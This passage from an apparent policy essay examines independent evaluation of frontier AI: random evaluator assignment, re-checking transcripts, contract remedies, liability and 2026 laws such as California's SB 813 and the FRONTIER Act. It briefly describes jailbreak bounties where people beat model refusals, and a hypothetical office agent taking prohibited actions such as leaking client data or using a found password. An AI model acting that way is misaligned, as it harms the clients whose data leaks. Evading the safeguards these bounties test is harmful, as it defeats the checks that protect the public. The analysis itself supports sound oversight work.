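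Even with a pool, the developer can still choose a lenient evaluator, so the administrator has to make the choice too, ideally at random from a list of qualified evaluators. Duflo and colleagues explain why each part of the arrangement depends on the others. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable. If nobody checks the auditors' work, a plant can secretly pay the one it is assigned. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, even an honest auditor will do it less thoroughly.

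Random assignment suits pollution readings better than evaluations of frontier AI. An evaluator may need weeks to learn a developer's systems, and a specialist in biological weapons can't replace a specialist in deception. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year at a time. An administrator could keep a separate list of evaluators for each speciality and assign them for two years. Even if a list had only three names, the developer could no longer pick the most lenient evaluator.

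Developers will object to giving strangers access to their most valuable secrets, so they could vet every evaluator on the list for security before they know which one they will get. They could also have the right to reject one assignment a year if they put a written reason on the public register. The register would make it easy to spot a developer that always rejected the toughest evaluator.

If the developers appoint the administrator's board, they can pressure the board instead of each evaluator. To prevent this, customers, insurers and independent experts could hold most of the seats. Government funding would replace the developers' money, but a government that wants its national AI companies to succeed has its own conflict of interest, and it can cut the budget after an embarrassing report.

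Customers could pay for tests directly. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Buyers of an AI office agent don't want to inflate its score. However, each would prefer that another buyer pay for the test, and they still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

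Hiring two evaluators is less of a safeguard than it seems if both depend on the same client. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA slices of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Two AI evaluators competing for a developer's next contract might similarly start to interpret doubtful trials more generously.

### Checking the evaluators' work

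The closest AI equivalent of the colleges' repeat measurements is to have a second team read the transcripts. After the evaluator has delivered its verdict, the administrator could choose 20% of engagements at random and send the records to another evaluator that doesn't know the result. At $60,000 each, eight checks a year would add $480,000, or 4%, to the $12 million pool.

How thorough the checks are matters as much as how often they happen. Suppose an evaluator scored three prohibited trials as harmless. If the second team reads a random 200 of the 1,000 transcripts, it has about a 49% chance of seeing at least one. If it checks only one engagement in five, the overall chance of discovery is about 10%. If leniency wins the evaluator $300,000 of future business, getting caught would have to cost it about $3 million to make honesty the better choice. Reading all 1,000 transcripts would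 roughly double the chance of discovery and halve the loss needed.

The checkers need records that nobody has edited, so the evaluator should publish a hash of each transcript when the trial ends. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the second team would need a few days with the model, as well as re-reading the transcripts, to see whether it can elicit a higher score, because weak elicitation leaves nothing suspicious in the transcripts.

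Gujarat's accuracy bonuses would be harder to copy in AI evaluation, because the colleges could measure with instruments, while two AI evaluators may honestly disagree about whether an agent was allowed to use a password it found. Paying evaluators to agree with each other could lead them all to make the same mistake. It would be safer to pay a flat fee and act only on errors that a third reviewer considers clear.

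Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US non-profit corporation that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The new body could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. A dishonest evaluator could then lose business, but only if customers valued accreditation or the law required it (the next section discusses licensing).

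A public register of verdicts would allow a much easier check, because outsiders could look for the pattern found among auditors in Gujarat, too many results just inside the limit. The specimen clause allows four prohibited trials. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% has about an 18% chance of exactly four and the same chance of exactly five, so a large set of honest results from such agents should contain similar numbers of each. If one evaluator reported 17 fours and a single five, that split would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the check needs dozens of comparable tests, and no evaluator has yet published that many results under one fixed criterion.

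## What follows from a pass or a fail

If the evaluator finds nine prohibited trials and publishes a fail on the register, the clauses described so far still allow the developer to sell the office agent to everyone. The criterion is enforceable only if a contract or a law attaches a consequence to the fail, gives someone the right to demand that consequence, and provides a way to settle disputes about the result.

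### Consequences in a contract

*The AI Benchmark*, a guide by the law firm Shumaker for companies that buy AI, calls a testing framework without consequences "just marketing and busywork". Its suggested remedies include rejecting the product, repairing and retesting it, cutting the price and ending the contract. A contract can also require the developer to delay a release or let the evaluator warn a regulator.

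| Consequence of a fail | Who could enforce it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of delivery | A customer whose purchase depends on a pass | The customer may have no other supplier |
| Repair and retest | The customer | Each retest is another chance to pass by luck |
| Withheld payment | The customer | The sum may be too small to matter to the developer |
| Delay of release | Whoever received the developer's promise to wait | The evaluator loses nothing if the developer breaks the promise |
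| Notice to a regulator | The evaluator, which can send the notice itself | The regulator may have no power to act |

A promise to delay a release is hard to enforce because courts usually make the party that breaks a contract pay for the other side's loss. If a developer promises the evaluator not to release an agent that fails and then releases it anyway, the evaluator loses almost nothing, so it would win almost nothing in court. It could ask a judge to stop the release, but the judge does not have to agree, and the release may happen before the judge decides. The parties could agree in advance on a sum the developer would owe for breaking the promise, though English and American courts may refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment.

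So that nobody has to sue, a customer could place the first $500,000 of its fee with a bank, which would pay the developer if the register shows a pass and return the money to the customer if it shows a fail.

### Why the public usually has no claim

A contract normally gives rights only to the parties that made it. If the developer breaks its agreement with the evaluator, the people whose data the agent leaks can't sue under that agreement, even though the test was meant to protect them.

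Outsiders can sometimes enforce a contract. American courts let an outsider enforce a promise that the parties intended for the outsider's benefit, and a British law of 1999 lets outsiders enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. The developer and evaluator could therefore say in their contract that the agent's customers may enforce the criterion. However, commercial contracts often exclude such rights, and a developer's lawyers will probably ask to exclude them.

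People harmed by the agent may be able to sue the developer, for example for negligence, even if they have no contract with it. They would have to prove that the developer was at fault and that this caused their loss. A published fail would help them, because it shows that the developer knew about the danger before selling the agent.

Suing the evaluator for a careless pass is harder. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue accountants for negligence over a balance sheet they had certified for someone else. The judges feared that a single mistake could expose an auditor to claims from an unlimited number of strangers. But in 1969 a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. An AI evaluator that lets a developer advertise its verdict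 may be in a position more like the magazine's than the accountants'.

According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, the question of who pays when a system passes a test and later causes harm is almost entirely unresolved. Fathom argues that this uncertainty deters new evaluators and leaves insurers with little basis for pricing the risk.

### A customer's acceptance test

An acceptance test is one that a product has to pass before the customer must accept and pay for it. An accounting firm that puts the specimen clause into its purchase contract gets its own claim against the developer. It can refuse an agent that fails and use the test result as a defence if the developer insists on payment.

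Shumaker recommends running the test with realistic data on the equipment the customer will use, not on the supplier's systems. An agent should only observe at first, then act with human approval, and act without approval only after it has passed the test repeatedly. If an update makes the results worse, the customer should have the right to return to the previous version.

A dispute procedure has to be fast, because a customer can't leave its office partly automated for a year. For the office agent, an expert whom both sides named in advance could rule on disputed trials within ten working days, while a court or arbitrator handles everything else. The contract should also specify whether the agent runs during a dispute. If it stays switched off until the expert decides, the developer has no reason to drag out the dispute.

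Acceptance tests mainly protect the buyer, and an accounting firm that buys an agent may tolerate more risk than its clients would. Small customers have to accept the developer's standard terms, but a government department or a large bank can insist on its own pass criterion. Smaller buyers benefit too if the developer then sells everyone the same improved agent.

### Bounties on safeguards

A company can also bind itself to strangers by publicly promising a reward. In the classic case, *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the company had advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its device three times a day for two weeks. Louisa Carlill did so, caught influenza and claimed the money. The company argued that the advertisement was not a serious promise, but the English Court of Appeal made it pay, partly because the advertisement said the company had put £1,000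 in a bank to show its sincerity.

AI developers make similar offers to people who can defeat their safeguards. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight levels, each with a question that the model was supposed to refuse. Two days later it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with one general method. Four people passed all the levels, one of them with a general method. Anthropic published the result and paid $55,000, although the two announced prizes totaled $30,000.

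Early in the challenge, a fault in the website let people advance without beating the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged the fault and fixed it. If the prize money had already been on offer, someone who had reached the last level that way could have argued that the website's display determined who had passed. Bounty terms therefore need a rule for faulty scoring, as does the specimen clause.

OpenAI set a similar condition for its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It offered $25,000 for the first single method that got the agent to answer all ten of the company's biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several methods. OpenAI could also choose to give smaller awards for partial success. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings, so the public relies on OpenAI to disclose whether anyone won.

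In these bounties, the company commits to a winning condition and a payout before it knows the result, and the winner has a strong incentive to claim the money. But paying a bounty costs the company very little compared with delaying a launch, and neither company promised to hold back a model if someone won. A bounty that nobody wins is also weak evidence of safety unless the public knows how many skilled people tried.

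### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers can give a pass or a fail consequences that no customer could negotiate. California and the sponsors of a federal bill both rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are government-approved evaluators.

| Instrument | Who sets the criteria | Who licenses evaluators | What a pass brings | What a fail triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, within the Code's requirements | Nobody; the developer judges their qualifications | Evidence that the developer is following the AI Act | The developer must reduce the risk before going ahead |
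| California SB 813 | The evaluator proposes its methods | A state agency, for evaluators that apply | A court may take the audit into account | Nothing automatic |
| California AB 1405 | The state law being audited, and recognised industry standards | The same agency keeps a compulsory register | Nothing | Suggested repairs in a report to the developer |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Congress sets a broad standard; evaluators propose the methods | The Department of Commerce | No legal protection for the developer | Recommended corrections; an emergency order in extreme cases |
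| White House accord | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |

None of the five contains a numerical pass mark.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Its safety chapter covers models that could cause harm on a very large scale. Signatories must test such a model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. They are also exempt from the independent testing if they looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find one. In that case, they must allow for the extra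 uncertainty when they judge the risk.

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. These protections are better than those in many private contracts.

The criteria are weaker because each developer sets its own acceptable level of risk, although it has to justify that level to the EU's AI Office. If a model exceeds the level, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

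NPR describes outside evaluation under the AI Act as recommended but not required. That is fair for a company that has not signed the Code, which may show compliance in some other way, but it understates what a signatory has committed to. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for breaking the Act but not merely for failing an evaluator's test, and the Code gives an injured customer no new right to sue.

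### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both Californian laws on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the first, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating IVOs. Applicants must submit their benchmarks and methods, and the agency checks their expertise, their independence and how they handle conflicts of interest. An IVO may take a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.

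The June version of the bill would have had the state write the criteria, through a seven-member commission that would publish a minimum standard and a more demanding one (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to do this for every industry, and that the legal status of the standards was unclear. The final law has no such commission, so each IVO proposes its own methods.

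The second law regulates auditors. From January 2029, they must register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with Californian AI law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not audit its own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone who worked at the company on the same subject in the past 12 months. The auditor must report deficiencies and gaps in its evidence to the company, but the law does not require anyone to publish the report. An auditor can lose its registration for breaking the rules, but the law sets no penalty for a company that does badly in the audit.

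A customer's test of the office agent would probably not need a registered auditor, because it measures the agent's behaviour, not the developer's compliance with state law. Registration will matter more where another law requires audits. For example, California now requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

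Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a developer to have an audit. Illinois's SB 315 does require yearly outside audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The committee's analysis reported in July that the legislature had passed it and that the governor intended to sign. The auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework, so the developer still writes many of the criteria.

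On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that brought most of the Californian deadlines forward to 2027. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), he also used the order to ask for advice by mid-November on placing IVOs inside frontier companies and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

### The FRONTIER Act

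The federal bill would create the strongest duties of the five, but only if Congress passes it. Its lead sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it in July. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December.

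The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO. These are companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would assess whether the developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough that the expected benefits of its models outweigh that risk. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

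That standard is far from a checkable criterion. Two careful evaluators could disagree enormously about a model's benefits, and a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a large risk to people who never use it. The licensing process would add some precision. Each IVO must submit a plan with its benchmarks, metrics and methods, the Department of Commerce must find the plan adequate, and the IVO can lose its licence if it seriously departs from it. The method would therefore be fixed, and known to the government, before the assessment. But the licensing rules do not require anyone to publish the plan, so outsiders could not check a report against it.

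The IVO must report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften a bad report before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond to the recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven more days to assess that plan. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy.

The developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing these deadlines or misleading the government. But the section on IVOs sets no penalty for failing the assessment, or for rejecting the corrections by the deadline. The Department of Commerce would have to write rules on when corrections are compulsory, which could close the gap. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools for making companies fix problems early.

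Under the bill, an IVO that finds an imminent danger of catastrophe would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a first order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. The bill gives officials few options between a recommendation and an emergency order.

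Another part of the bill could make a developer's own thresholds enforceable. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer committed in its framework not to release a model that scored above a stated limit on a biological weapons test, releasing one anyway could break federal law. However, the developer could change the limit first and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change.

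Only the federal Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could seek these penalties. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier auditing, which could displace the audits in Illinois.

### The White House accord

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA promised to monitor their own systems and to have them evaluated by outsiders in a one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (CNBC, 2026).

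The accord's commitments are voluntary and have no legal force of their own. The accord attaches no criterion, deadline or penalty to the promise of outside evaluation, so a company could keep that promise by hiring an evaluator for a narrow test and ignoring the result.

A public promise can still have some legal effect. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its safety practices when none had, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. The accord may also make it embarrassing for a company to refuse an evaluator, at least while journalists are paying attention.

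### Should a pass bring legal protection?

According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version of California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model later led to a lawsuit, the developer would have had a legal presumption in its favour, which the injured person would have had to overcome.

Supporters of legal protection for developers that pass expect it to make developers seek tests they would otherwise avoid, which is a serious advantage when testing is voluntary. Suppose testing costs $500,000 and the protection saves a developer an average of $5 million in claims. A developer with a 60% chance of passing would still gain $2.5 million on average by taking the test. It would also have a reason to make its agent safer first.

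Critics expect the same reward to draw developers to lenient evaluators. If a strict evaluator would pass the agent 60% of the time and a lenient one 95% of the time, choosing the lenient one is worth another $1.75 million to the developer. Evidence from car inspections and credit ratings makes this worry hard to dismiss. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on big AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping".

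Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But catastrophes are rare. If a lenient IVO has five clients, each with a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year, it could work for about 20 years on average before a catastrophe exposed it. Officials could catch it sooner by using their power to order a second assessment that tries to reproduce the first, much like the repeat measurements that kept auditors honest in Gujarat.

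The bill protects evaluators more than developers. A licensed IVO could not be sued over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and following the official rules would be a complete defence. This protection makes sense because METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff and could never pay for $1 billion in damage. But it also removes one of the few reasons evaluators have to be careful. Brown would like specialised insurance for auditors. Insurers could compensate victims and charge careless evaluators more, but they could not cover the largest disasters in full.

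Under the compromise in California's final wording, a qualifying audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. Lawyers writing for Mondaq say the exact meaning is unclear but think an audit may help a company defend itself. The wording applies whether or not the company passed the audit, so an injured person could presumably also use a bad result against the company. If so, developers have less to gain from an easy pass and more reason to fear a genuine fail.

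Full immunity would be a poor fit for a statistical criterion, because an agent that passes will still cause some harm. If the office agent's true rate of prohibited actions is 0.2%, it takes one in about 20 of its 10,000 daily tasks. Putting these right at $200 each costs $4,000 a day, which the clients whose data leaked should not have to pay. A pass could instead protect the developer from punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct, but the developer would still have to compensate the people harmed. The protection could cover only the version and the dangers that the evaluator tested, and lapse if the developer had withheld evidence.
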